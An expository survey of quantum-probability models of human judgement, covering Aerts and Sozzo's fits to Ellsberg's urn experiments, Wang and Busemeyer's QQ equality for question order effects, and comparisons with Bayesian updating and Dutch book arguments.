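There is also a gap between the fit and the model's rule for preferences, which is that a person prefers whichever bet has the higher expected utility in the current state. If everyone faced the urn in state w1, everyone would choose f1. The 19 people who chose f2 must have faced the urn in a different state, or chance must have played a part in their decisions, but the three-colour fit includes neither possibility.

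### Giving the choice its own measurement

Aerts and colleagues had already handled this better in their 2013 paper, where they treated the choice between two bets as a measurement with its own projections, separate from the measurement of colour. They chose the states by hand, with 45 yellow and 15 black balls for the first comparison and the reverse for the second. They then looked for projections that would give probabilities of 0.68 and 0.69 in these states, and 0.5 in the ground state. In this version the Born rule gives the shares, so the model doesn't need to use a utility in their place.

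Comparing the two papers shows how little the data constrain the state. The same 59 people's choices correspond to 15 black balls in one version and 4.2 in the other. The states in the 2013 version aren't orthogonal either.

Aerts and colleagues also argued that quantum effects are unavoidable in their model. They combined the "no black balls" state with the "no yellow balls" state and noted that this can change the probability of red, even to zero. With real amplitudes, the probability of red stays at 1/3 only if the combination contains just one of the two states. They then showed that, with real amplitudes, no compatible measurements reproduce the data. A modeller must therefore use either complex amplitudes, which bring interference, or incompatible measurements.

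This conclusion depends on how the states are built. The later model doesn't construct w1 and w2 by combining the two extremes, and it needs only real amplitudes. The argument also compares only quantum models, so it can't show that a classical model would fail. The paper's printed solution for complex amplitudes has an error: one vector should have length one, but its amplitudes have sizes of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.90, and their squares add up to 1.175.

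### The two-urn model

*Quantum Structures in Human Decision-making* (Sozzo, 2018) models another of Ellsberg's examples and returns to treating the choice as a separate measurement. Urn I holds 100 balls, red or black in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The labels f1 to f4 now stand for new bets, each of which pays 100 dollars if a particular colour is drawn from a particular urn: red from urn I (f1), red from urn II (f2), black from urn I (f3) and black from urn II (f4).

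Two hundred people each chose between f1 and f2 and between f3 and f4. The known odds were chosen both times (f2 and f4) by 158 people, and the unknown odds both times (f1 and f3) by 26. Ten chose f1 and f4, and six chose f2 and f3. In total, 82 per cent preferred f2 to f1, and 84 per cent preferred f4 to f3.

The questionnaire didn't let people say they were indifferent, and someone who thinks red and black equally likely in urn I can choose any of these bets without contradicting expected utility theory. But if such people had picked at random, the bets with known odds would not have been so much more popular.

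With only two colours, the model fits in a plane. Both urns start in the state (1, 1)/√2, which gives each colour a probability of 1/2. Pondering leaves urn II in this state, because its odds are known. It moves urn I to the state v12 when a person compares f1 with f2, and to v34 when the person compares f3 with f4:

v12 = (√α, √(1 − α))

v34 = (√(1 − α), −√α)

The number α is the probability of red in the first comparison and of black in the second. If α is below 1/2, the bet on urn I has the lower expected utility in both comparisons. In the first, for example, W(f1) is αu(100) + (1 − α)u(0), while W(f2) is the plain average of u(100) and u(0).

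To model the decision between f1 and f2, Sozzo adds a new axis m to the plane. The probability of choosing f2 is the squared length of the projection of v12 onto m. A second axis, n, gives the probability of choosing f4 in the same way. He requires these probabilities to be 0.82 and 0.84. He also requires both to be 1/2 in the ground state, because people who don't care about ambiguity should split evenly. His solution has α = 0.148, which amounts to about 15 red balls out of 100 in the first comparison and 15 black ones in the second.

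This corrects the main fault of the three-colour fit. An even split now corresponds to the ground state, and the fit no longer gives meaning to an arbitrary unit of utility. But the fit no longer uses utilities at all. The expected utilities determine which bet is better, the axes m and n determine how many people choose it, and no rule connects the two. The model would give the same 82 per cent for a prize of one dollar or a million dollars, unless the size of the prize also changed the state or the axis.

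Sozzo still assumes that the two states after pondering are orthogonal. This assumption no longer sets a utility scale, but it forces the two shifts to mirror each other, so red is exactly as scarce in the first comparison as black is in the second.

The phases still have no effect on the choices. The amplitudes of v12 are real, and in that case the requirement of an even split in the ground state forces the interference term to be zero. For the first choice, what remains is

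0.045 × 0.148 + 0.955 × 0.852 = 0.82

where 0.045 and 0.955 are the squared amplitudes of m. An ordinary process in two steps gives the same result. A person first imagines drawing a ball from urn I, which comes out red with probability 0.148 and black with probability 0.852. The person then chooses f2 with probability 0.045 after red and 0.955 after black. The law of total probability holds exactly.

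### More parameters than data

The three-colour fit uses 11 unknowns (six phases, four amplitude sizes and one utility difference) to reproduce two observed shares. Aerts and Sozzo also count 11 equations, but these can't all be independent, since two of the phases can still take any value.

In the two-urn model, Sozzo sets the phases by hand and solves for five numbers, α and the two amplitudes of each axis. Because each axis has length one, only three of these numbers are free, but two observed shares are still too few to determine α. Any value from 0 to 0.16 fits perfectly if the two axes change to match, so urn I could have anywhere from 0 to 16 red balls in the first comparison.

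Both models are fitted only to the overall share for each choice, not to the number of people who made each of the four possible combinations of choices. If all 200 people had faced urn I in the same states and chance had settled each decision independently, about 138 would have taken the known odds both times and about six the unknown odds both times. The actual numbers were 158 and 26, which suggests that people came to the experiment with lasting differences in attitude. The Brussels account allows for such differences, because a person's attitude determines the state after pondering, but including them would require still more parameters.

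Sozzo (2019) extended the two-urn model to managers' decisions in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space*. The data came from an experiment by Ho, Keller and Keltyka with 40 business students. Asked about beating a return-on-investment target, 66 per cent of them preferred a known 63 per cent chance of success to a chance somewhere between 42 and 84 per cent. Asked about missing the target, 59 per cent preferred a chance of failure somewhere between 40 and 80 per cent to a known 60 per cent chance. The students tended to avoid unknown odds for gains and to seek them for losses.

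Sozzo reproduces this by lowering the uncertain chance of success from 0.63 to 0.58 and the uncertain chance of failure from 0.60 to 0.55. He presents the shift of 0.05 as one solution and doesn't derive it. The direction of each shift comes from what most students chose, so the model describes the reversal between gains and losses without predicting it.

Sozzo anticipates the objection that such models are "ad hoc". He replies that they follow from a general theory of decisions, which must be able to represent any further test on the same entity. He believes the theory can do this because it treats a decision as an interaction between a mind and an entity in a specific state. He concedes that the behavioural meaning of the parameters is "not trivial to interpret at this stage of the research" and calls for new tests.

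This reply would be more convincing if a state fitted to one choice predicted another. In w1, black has a probability below 0.05, so a bet on black should look worse than a known 10 per cent chance of the same prize. Researchers could easily offer people that choice, but it would be a new comparison, and therefore a new pondering context, and the theory doesn't specify what state would result. A failed prediction would therefore count only against the assumption that the state had stayed the same.

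### State-dependent expected utility

Aerts and Sozzo see these models as a first step towards a general theory they call quantum expected utility theory. Each bet f has a utility operator, and the bet's expected utility W_v(f) depends on the state v of the conceptual entity. A person in state v prefers f to g if W_v(f) is greater than W_v(g). People still maximise expected utility, as in Savage's theory, but their subjective probabilities change whenever the state changes.

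The general definition allows two bets to depend on different sets of projections. For example, the bets could pay according to the answers to two incompatible questions. Phases could then affect which bet has the higher expected utility. Ellsberg's bets don't use this feature, because all the bets in each example depend on the colour of a ball.

Aerts and Sozzo describe their theory as "still at a descriptive level". Savage's representation theorem derives expected utility from axioms about preferences. A quantum version would have to state which patterns of preference are equivalent to maximising a state-dependent expected utility. *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility* acknowledges that its framework doesn't come from such a theorem. Sozzo raised the possibility of one in 2018 but left it outside the scope of his paper.

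Without such axioms, it is hard to know which choices the theory rules out. In the three-colour model, w1 can make either f1 or f2 the better bet, and w2 can make either f3 or f4 better, so the model can fit every possible pair of choices in Ellsberg's experiment. Aerts and Sozzo regard this flexibility as a strength, because the model can also describe people who seek unknown odds and people who obey the sure-thing principle.

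## The belief-state view: answering a question changes the person

Most researchers in quantum cognition use the same vectors and projections as the Brussels group, but they treat the state as a person's beliefs. The best-known versions of this view come from the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Emmanuel Pothos, the communication researcher Zheng Wang and the computer scientist Peter Bruza.

Traditional psychological models assume that an answer reflects the person's state just before the measurement, as Wang et al. (2013) point out. By contrast, Wang and Busemeyer write that a measurement "does not simply record a phenomenon, but it creates one". According to Blutner and beim Graben, Busemeyer and Bruza argued similarly in a 2012 book that judgements create the context in which they take place.

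Wang and Busemeyer argue that people construct answers only when asked because mental capacity is limited. Representing definite opinions on two politicians at once takes four dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to consider the politicians one at a time, but then certainty about one brings uncertainty about the other. With practice, people may build the four-dimensional representation, so order should matter less for familiar pairs of questions. In field experiments during the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, order effects shrank as election day approached. This fits the theory, but it also fits any account in which people form firmer opinions during a campaign.

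Wang and Busemeyer (2013) set out the view as four postulates in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*. Each dimension of the space stands for a pattern of features that the person may or may not believe an object has. Answering a question means fitting the belief to one of the possible answers, much as a statistician fits data with a regression. The squared length of the belief's projection onto that answer is like the share of the data that the regression explains. After answering, the person keeps only the part of the belief that fits the answer.

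The same view covers judgements that people make silently. In a famous experiment, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. They typically judge it more probable that she is a feminist and a bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which classical probability rules out. Busemeyer and Wang draw the belief state almost at right angles to "bank teller", so projecting it directly onto that axis gives a probability of only 0.02. In their model, a person judging the combination first silently answers yes to whether Linda is a feminist, which changes the belief state as a spoken answer would. Projecting the state onto "feminist" and then onto "bank teller" gives 0.09.

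### Eight probabilities from one arrow

Suppose a person's belief state is an arrow at 0 degrees. The yes axes for questions A and B are at 30 and 75 degrees, and the no axes are at 120 and 165 degrees, respectively. If A comes first, the probability of answering yes to A is cos² 30°, or 0.75. If B comes first, the probability of answering yes to B is cos² 75°, or 0.067.

Once the person has answered A, the arrow lies on one of A's axes. Each of A's axes is at 45 degrees to each of B's, so the probability of yes to B is 0.5, whatever the first answer was. Likewise, the probability of yes to A is 0.5 after either answer to B. The table gives the probability of each pair of answers.

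| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A, yes to B | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.067 × 0.5 = 0.033 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.933 × 0.5 = 0.467 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.067 × 0.5 = 0.033 |
| No to A, no to B | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.933 × 0.5 = 0.467 |

Asking B second instead of first raises the probability of a yes to B from 0.067 to 0.5, and asking A second lowers the probability of a yes to A from 0.75 to 0.5. The person starts out almost certain to say no to B, but answering A makes yes and no equally likely.

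Wang and Busemeyer use a similar drawing for two politicians, also with 45 degrees between the yes axes. The probability that a respondent calls a politician honest is 0.70 for one and 0.96 for the other when the question about that politician comes first, and 0.50 for either when it comes second. They chose the angles to produce this pattern, so the drawing illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence for it.

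### Why agreement does not depend on order

Every row of the table changes with the order, but the probability that the two answers agree (both yes or both no) stays the same. It is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 when A comes first and 0.033 + 0.467 = 0.5 when B comes first. Wang and Busemeyer proved that the probability of agreement is the same in both orders for any belief state and any two yes-no questions, in any number of dimensions. They call this result the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", and state it in terms of disagreement.

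A short proof uses the algebra of projections. Write S for the state, A and B for the projections onto the two yes answers, and 1 for the operation that leaves the arrow alone. Then 1 − A projects onto no to A, and BAS means S projected onto yes to A and then onto yes to B. The probability of two yes answers is the squared length of BAS, which is its dot product with itself. Projecting twice onto the same answer has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A and BB = B. A projection can also move from one side of a dot product to the other. Together these rules give:

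P(yes to A, then yes to B) = S · (ABA)S

P(no to A, then no to B) = S · (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A)S

Multiplying out the second operator, without changing the order of A and B, gives:

(1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA

Adding the ABA from the first line cancels the last term. The operator for agreement, in the order A then B, is therefore:

1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves this unchanged, so the answers agree equally often in both orders. They must also disagree equally often, because the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing add up to 1.

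Wang and Busemeyer reached the result by another route, which also shows how large the order effects are. They define a similarity index h, which in the plane is the cosine of the angle between the arrow's projections onto the two yes axes. Write P(A) and P(B) for the probabilities of a yes when each question comes first. Then the change in each probability when the question moves to second place is:

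Change for B = 2P(yes to A, then yes to B) − 2h√(P(A)P(B))

Change for A = 2P(yes to B, then yes to A) − 2h√(P(A)P(B))

In the example, h is cos 45°, or 0.707, and the last term is 0.317. The changes are 0.750 − 0.317 = 0.433 for B and 0.067 − 0.317 = −0.250 for A, as in the table. The QQ equality follows because the last term is the same in both lines.

The equality has no adjustable numbers. If the rates of disagreement differ, no choice of arrow or axes can make the model fit, so this prediction is much riskier than the fits to Ellsberg's bets. Wang and Busemeyer found that most of the polls they examined agree with it.

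The proof assumes that only the first answer changes the state before the second question. Suppose an interviewer makes a remark between A and B that turns the arrow 15 degrees anticlockwise. After a yes to A, the arrow moves from 30 to 45 degrees, which is 30 degrees from B's yes axis. After a no, it moves from 120 to 135 degrees, which is 30 degrees from B's no axis. The probability of agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the interviewer makes no remark when B comes first, the probability for that order stays at 0.5, and the equality fails.

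### A stricter rule for one-dimensional answers

When each answer is a single axis, the probability of answering yes to B after yes to A depends only on the angle between the two axes. That angle is the same in both directions, so the probability of yes to B given yes to A must equal the probability of yes to A given yes to B. Physicists call this constraint the law of reciprocity. Classical conditional probabilities don't have to be symmetric. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play basketball professionally.

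Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, worked out what the law implies for two yes-no questions. If the yes axes are at an angle δ, the second answer matches the first with probability cos² δ, whether the first answer is yes or no and whichever question comes first. The angle δ therefore fixes all eight conditional probabilities. In the example they are all 0.5, because the axes are 45 degrees apart. If B's yes axis were at 60 degrees, the second answer would match the first with probability 0.75 in all four cases. The QQ equality follows because the overall probability of agreement is cos² δ in either order.

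A model can satisfy the QQ equality without reciprocity if it has enough dimensions for an answer to be a whole plane. In a space with axes x, y and z, let yes to A be the x axis and no to A the plane of y and z. Let no to B be the line through (1, −1, 0), and yes to B the plane at right angles to that line. For a person in the state (0.6, 0, 0.8), the probability of yes to B after a yes to A is 0.5, but the probability of yes to A after a yes to B is only 0.11. The two answers still agree with probability 0.18 in both orders, as the QQ equality requires.

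Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, call models with one-dimensional answers "toy" models, useful for drawings. Their working models represent answers by larger subspaces, so a failure of reciprocity would not count against them. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this but want a justification for the added dimensions. They also note that many researchers think of complex answers as combinations of elementary ones, each with its own axis. If so, answers to elementary questions should obey the stricter rule. Testing this would require researchers to agree on which questions are elementary.

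Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the stricter rule also holds for a group whose members have different axes, because it holds for each member and averaging preserves it. This is true if every member counts equally. But an average over the people who said yes to A gives more weight to members who were likely to say yes.

Suppose the two questions share the same axes for half of a group, so the answers always match, and 90 per cent of that half say yes to A. For the other half, the axes are 45 degrees apart, and 10 per cent say yes to A. Among everyone who says yes to A, the share who also say yes to B is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Among everyone who says no to A, the share who also say no to B is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The rule requires these shares to be equal, and they are equal within each half. So a poll might break the rule only because people differ. The QQ equality avoids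 this problem because it concerns shares of the whole group. In this example, the answers match 75 per cent of the time in both orders.

### Does it matter whose state it is?

On the Brussels view, all respondents to a poll face the same conceptual entity in the same initial state. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015), in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*, attribute the differences between respondents to how they choose an answer.

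They picture a question as an elastic band stretched between its two answers. The state is a point that drops onto the band and sticks to it. The band then breaks at a random place, and the piece with the point on it contracts, pulling the point to one of the answers. If the band is equally likely to break anywhere, the probabilities follow the Born rule. But each respondent's band may break more easily in some places than in others, so two people can have different probabilities of saying yes to an entity in the same state. On the belief-state view, everyone follows the Born rule, and people's probabilities differ because their arrows point in different directions.

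The answers to two questions can't show whether respondents share a starting state, although they could in a model without complex phases. Suppose that 75 per cent of people say yes to A when it comes first, and that the yes axes for A and B are 45 degrees apart in the plane. Without complex phases, if everyone starts with the same arrow, it must be 30 degrees from A's yes axis, on one side or the other. The share who say yes to B when it comes first must then be either 6.7 or 93.3 per cent. If people start with different arrows, it can be anything in between. But a shared state with a complex phase can produce the same range of values.

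The QQ equality can't distinguish between the interpretations either. *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018), an overview of the Brussels approach, adopts the Born and Lüders rules for conceptual entities, and these lead to the same equality. The predictions differ only when the interpretation leads researchers to use different mathematics. For example, models with elastic bands that break unevenly don't have to satisfy the equality.

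### Reading a statement as a rotation

So far, only answers have changed the belief state. A pondering context changes the state before any answer, and the closest the belief-state view comes to this is a model of how people use rating scales. Wang and Busemeyer (2016) built the model in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* for an experiment in which 131 students watched 12 public service announcements. After each one, the students rated from 1 to 9 how effective it was for themselves and for their friends, giving the two ratings in random order.

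The model gives each person an internal scale of 99 levels, with 11 levels for each rating. If the rating for oneself comes first, it works as follows:

1. The belief state starts out spread evenly over the 11 middle levels, which belong to a rating of 5.
2. The person evaluates the announcement from their own viewpoint. This is a unitary change, in which amplitude spreads between neighbouring levels while a constant force pushes it up or down the scale.
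3. The person gives a rating, say 7. The Born rule gives the probability of this rating, and the Lüders rule then keeps only the 11 levels that belong to it.
4. To take their friends' viewpoint, the person reverses the unitary change from step 2 and makes another one, with its own force and rate of spreading. They then give the second rating.

Wang and Busemeyer compare this to anchoring and adjustment, the psychological idea that people reach a judgement by starting from one value and adjusting it. The first rating is the anchor, and step 4 adjusts it. Busemeyer and Wang later used the same model for opinions on political and social issues, in an experiment that repeated a question. In that version, the unitary change moves the person's belief up or down the scale depending on how valid a statement seems to them.

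The students rated the announcements as more effective for themselves than for their friends. The average gap was 0.50 points when they rated themselves first and 0.23 when they rated their friends first. Wang and Busemeyer compared their quantum model with a classical one, a Markov random walk, in which the person is at exactly one level at any moment and moves up or down at random. Each model had five adjustable numbers and was fitted to two tables, one for each order, that showed how often every pair of ratings occurred. The quantum model accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the tables and the Markov model for 54 per cent.

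With five adjustable numbers for two tables of 81 entries, the fit is much tighter than the Ellsberg models achieve. But the Markov model reached 92 per cent when Wang and Busemeyer fitted it to each table separately. They think the quantum model did better on both tables together because it returns to a neutral viewpoint between ratings. They acknowledge that a classical model could also include a partial return, though it would need another adjustable number. The quantum model also captures very little of the order effect. It predicts gaps of 0.11 and 0.08 points, a difference of 0.03, while the observed gaps differ by 0.27.

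Because step 4 reverses the rotation, the rotation doesn't add a new kind of change to the earlier model. Turning the arrow gives the same probabilities as leaving it in place and turning the axes the other way. The example with A at 30 degrees and B at 75 gives the same results with a single yes axis at 0 degrees, where the arrow starts. Reading A turns the arrow 30 degrees clockwise, so the probability of yes is again 0.75. A yes puts the arrow back on the axis. To move on to B, the person turns the arrow 30 degrees anticlockwise, which undoes the reading of A, and then 75 degrees clockwise. The arrow is now 45 degrees from the axis, so the probability of yes is 0.5, as before. The QQ equality therefore still holds for yes-no questions in this version.

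This also helps with an objection to how Wang and Busemeyer select polls. They exclude polls that give background information before each question, because the information also changes the person's state. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi reply that a pollster could put the same information in the question's wording, so it is unclear why it should count as a separate influence. The rating model suggests that information is part of the question if it affects only the current evaluation, because the person leaves it behind on moving to the next question. Information with a lasting effect breaks the assumption behind the QQ equality, whether it comes before the question or in its wording.

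In this model, pondering a statement changes the probability of each answer to it, but affects later answers only if the person answers that statement. Suppose a person reads A, doesn't answer it, even silently, and moves on to B. The arrow turns 30 degrees clockwise, 30 degrees back and then 75 degrees clockwise, which leaves it where it would be if the person had never read A. Aerts and Sozzo also start each of Ellsberg's comparisons from the ground state, but they give no rule for how the urn returns to it after the first choice.

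## How a change of state differs from Bayesian updating

Projections, rotations and Bayesian updating all change a person's probabilities. They differ in what starts the change and in how closely the new probabilities must agree with the old ones.

| | Bayesian updating | Lüders rule | Unitary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Subsets of one set of possibilities | Lines, planes or larger subspaces, which need not share the same axes | As for the Lüders rule |
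| What starts the change | Learning a fact | Giving an answer | An influence that produces no answer |
| A then B, or B then A | Same result | Can differ unless the projections commute | Can differ |
| New probabilities, averaged over the possible answers | Equal to the old ones | Can differ from the old ones | No answers to average over |

Bayesian updating removes the possibilities that a fact rules out and keeps the rest in the same proportions. The order of the facts doesn't affect the result, because the same possibilities remain in any order.

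The last row of the table follows from the law of total probability, which implies that a Bayesian can expect evidence to change a probability, but can't expect it to raise or lower that probability on average. Suppose a witness is about to report whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn is red, and the bettor gives each colour a probability of 1/3. If the witness says it is red, the probability of black falls to 0. If the witness says it isn't red, which has a probability of 2/3, the probability of black rises to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as before the report.

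Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025) give a general definition of this in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*. They call a measurement non-invasive if the possible states after it, weighted by their probabilities, average to the state before it. The law of total probability then holds for any later question.

A unitary change of state requires no evidence. Classical probabilities can also change without evidence if the thing they describe may have changed, as when a cup of tea has probably gone cold after an hour. But comparing two bets doesn't change which balls are in an urn, so a Bayesian has no such reason to revise the odds.

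### When the Lüders rule gives the Bayesian answer

As before, S is the state, and A and B are the projections onto yes to each question. By the Born and Lüders rules, the probability of yes to B after yes to A is:

P(B after A) = |BAS|² / |AS|² = [S · (ABA)S] / [S · AS]

If the projections commute, ABA equals AAB, which is AB. This is the projection onto the directions that A and B share, so the numerator is the probability of "A and B". The formula becomes P(A and B)/P(A), which is Bayesian updating.

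The urn's ground state is (1, 1, 1)/√3, with axes for red, yellow and black. A report that the ball isn't red projects this state to (0, 1, 1)/√3, which is rescaled to (0, 1, 1)/√2. The probability of black is now 1/2, as in the Bayesian calculation.

No report about the ball's colour could produce the state w1, in which yellow has a probability of 0.620 and black 0.047. Ruling out red leaves yellow and black equally probable, and ruling out yellow or black reduces that colour's probability to zero. To explain the shift to w1, a Bayesian therefore needs evidence about something other than the drawn ball's colour, such as how the urn was filled.

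### The interference term

The law of total probability can fail because the state has two parts, AS and (1 − A)S, and both contribute to B. If nobody asks A, the projection onto yes to B is BS = BAS + B(1 − A)S. Squaring its length gives:

P(B) = |BAS|² + |B(1 − A)S|² + 2(BAS) · (B(1 − A)S)

The first two terms add up to the probability of answering yes to B when A is asked first. The last is the interference term, which uses only the real part of the dot product when the amplitudes are complex. It vanishes when the projections commute, because the dot product then contains A(1 − A), which is zero.

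In the plane example with the axes at 30 and 75 degrees, the probability of answering yes to B is 0.067 when B is asked on its own and 0.5 when it is asked after A. The interference term is the difference, 0.067 − 0.5 = −0.433.

Khrennikov (2023), in *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling*, links this failure to logic. Classical logic obeys a distributive law, which says that "B and (A or not-A)" means the same as "(B and A) or (B and not-A)". A set of projections and their negations obeys this law only if all the projections commute. In the plane, the line for yes to B meets each of A's axes only at the origin, so "B and A" and "B and not-A" are both impossible. B itself is possible, so it doesn't split into those two parts.

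### Two orders are two experiments

Khrennikov also points out that "and" is commutative in quantum logic, because the overlap of two subspaces doesn't depend on which comes first. Order matters only for a sequence, such as answering yes to A and then yes to B.

A difference between the two orders doesn't contradict classical probability. Suppose a pollster tosses a coin to decide the order. One classical set of possibilities can then contain every combination of coin toss and answers. For the plane example, it gives:

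P(yes to both, given A first) = 0.375

P(yes to both, given B first) = 0.033

No axiom of probability requires two probabilities with different conditions to be equal. A contradiction appears only if we also assume that each person has a fixed pair of answers that the questions merely reveal.

In *The rational status of quantum cognition*, Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017) give an everyday case where this assumption fails. A baby sleeps on her front 90 per cent of the time. Checking on her wakes her, and she moves around before going back to sleep. Suppose she is equally likely to end up on her front or her back after a check. The probability that her parents find her on her front at 10 pm and on her back at 11 pm is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If they check only at 11 pm, the probability of finding her on her back is 0.1. Finding her on her front and then on her back is more probable than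 finding her on her back in a single check, because the 10 pm check changes how she is likely to be lying at 11 pm.

### The context as evidence

A Bayesian can go further and argue that a question or an offer is a fact that people learn. Pothos and colleagues describe how someone asked about their romantic life, and then about life in general, may take the second question to be about everything except romance. People expect a speaker to ask for something new, so the first question is evidence about what the second one means. On this account, the context is one of the things a person conditions on, and Bayesian updating can describe its effect.

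Pothos and colleagues tested whether context changes a question in this way. About 600 people recruited online read the description of Linda and estimated how many of 100 women like her were bank tellers. One group saw this question alone on a screen, and the other saw it alongside questions about how many were feminists and how many were both. The typical estimate was about 9 women in the first group and 11 in the second, converted from the published averages of logarithms. This small difference fits a Bayesian inference about meaning and a changed belief state equally well.

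The same reasoning can produce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose a bettor thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 40 yellow and 20 black balls or the reverse, so the expected number of each is 30. The bets are free, so the organiser only pays out. The bettor suspects that the organiser knows the contents and tends to offer bets on scarce colours.

| | 20 black balls | 40 black balls |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
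| Chance of being offered f1 or f2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of being offered f3 or f4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The bettor now learns "I was offered f1 or f2". Bayesian updating gives:

P(20 black, given this offer) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The expected number of black balls falls to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28. Red, with 30 balls, is now the better bet, so the bettor chooses f1. By the same calculation, an offer of f3 or f4 lowers the expected number of yellow balls to 28, so the bettor chooses f4. Averaged over the two offers, the expected number of balls of each colour is still 30. Ordinary Bayesian updating of a single set of probabilities therefore produces both preferences.

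The example works only if the bettor receives only one of the offers, but in Ellsberg's experiment people make both choices. If a second offer about the same urn arrives in the same way, it cancels the first, so the bettor's probability for 20 black balls returns to 0.5 and f3 and f4 look equally good. If the bettor knows from the start that everyone gets both offers, neither offer is evidence. The pattern reappears only if the bettor believes that someone fills or selects the urn separately for each comparison.

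This account therefore has to add a variable for the organiser's motives and let beliefs vary with the offer. The chances of 0.6 and 0.4 were also chosen only to produce the required result. Swapping them would produce a preference for unknown odds. Pothos and colleagues make this criticism of classical accounts in general, because conditioning on context is typically "post hoc" and can fit a shift in any direction. They argue that quantum theory does better because it specifies how the probabilities in different contexts are related.

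That advantage holds for pairs of questions, where the geometry leads to the QQ equality. It disappears for Ellsberg's bets, since Aerts and Sozzo also choose w1 and w2 to match people's choices. The Bayesian version at least suggests a test. If bettors watch a coin toss decide which pair of bets they are offered, they learn nothing about the urn from the offer. Their preference for known odds should then vanish under the Bayesian version, but remain if pondering alone changes the state.

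### Can a trader exploit someone whose state changes?

A theory can accurately describe how people choose without being a good guide to how they should choose. *In search for a standard of rationality* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2014) distinguishes descriptive theories of what people do from normative theories of how they ought to reason.

The best-known normative argument for classical probability involves a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The argument treats people's probabilities as the prices at which they would buy or sell bets. They are exposed to a Dutch book if and only if those prices break the classical axioms. In *The Bayesian boom*, Hahn (2014) applies this argument to quantum models of the Linda problem and argues that a theory that permits the conjunction fallacy also permits a sure loss.

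In Busemeyer and Wang's drawing, "bank teller" has a probability of 0.02 and "feminist and bank teller" has a probability of 0.09. A person who priced bets by these probabilities would sell a one-dollar bet on the first for 2 cents and buy a one-dollar bet on the second for 9 cents. If Linda is both, the two payouts cancel, and if she isn't a bank teller, neither bet pays, so the person loses 7 cents in both cases. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the person also has to pay out a dollar and loses $1.07.

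Pothos and colleagues reply that quantum probabilities are safe from a Dutch book as long as nobody mixes bets from different contexts. If "bank teller" means one thing alone and another beside "feminist", then "bank teller and feminist" can be true while "bank teller" alone is false, and the sure loss disappears. The baby's position is one such case, because an earlier check alters a later one. Another is a family that calls both a pet fish and a grandfather "Bubbles". A heart attack is far more likely once a mention of the supermarket shows that the speaker means the grandfather.

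But this defence doesn't justify the Linda judgement, as Pothos and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could check a public record to see whether she is a bank teller, and the answer wouldn't depend on what else had been asked about her. Pothos and colleagues call the usual answer a fallacy, but they attribute the mistake to treating compatible questions as incompatible, not to the calculation that follows.

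The same distinction determines whether a change of state over time is harmful. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos, 2017) describes a customer who can buy a smartphone for 300 dollars. An excellent phone is worth 600 dollars to her and a standard one 100. She gives "excellent" a probability of 0.25, so the phone's expected value is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 dollars. This is below the price, so she doesn't buy it.

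The seller then talks about which celebrities use the phone, and she asks whether her idol does. In the model, the axes for glamour are at 45 degrees to those for quality. After a truthful answer, whether yes or no, the probability of "excellent" is 0.5. The phone is now worth 350 (the paper prints 400, a slip that doesn't affect the argument), and she buys it.

A Bayesian customer could also move from 0.25 to 0.5 after one answer, but the other answer would then have to take her below 0.25, so the seller couldn't be sure of a sale. In the quantum model the direction of the change is predictable, and the interference term gives its size. The celebrity's taste hasn't altered the phone, so the seller profits from a change in the customer alone. If asking had altered the phone, as checking alters the baby's position, the new price could be correct.

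Danilov and colleagues nevertheless prove that the Lüders rule is the consistent way to update beliefs about quantum events. They require that after learning A, a person cares only about what bets pay if A is true, and that learning A doesn't reverse a preference between two bets that pay the same if A is false. These conditions lead to Bayesian updating in classical theory and to the Lüders rule in quantum theory, where the second condition applies only to bets whose projections commute with A. The smartphone bet doesn't commute with the question about glamour, so the customer can satisfy both conditions and still be open to manipulation.

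The theorem also doesn't justify changes of state caused by pondering, because it covers only changes that follow from learning something. In Aerts and Sozzo's model, a bet that pays $100 on black is worth $4.70 to a person in state w1 and $62.40 in w2, if the person values money in proportion to its amount. Someone who sold the bet at its w1 value and bought it back at its w2 value would lose $57.70, whatever colour came up. The Brussels account can avoid this result by treating the sale as a new pondering context, but it doesn't specify the state in that context, so we can't tell from it whether the person would be protected from such a loss.

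Hahn adds an argument based on accuracy, which doesn't depend on betting. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Judged by the customer's starting belief of 0.25, the expected penalty for staying at 0.25 is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and moving to 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Bayesian updating instead minimises expected inaccuracy given what a person has learned.

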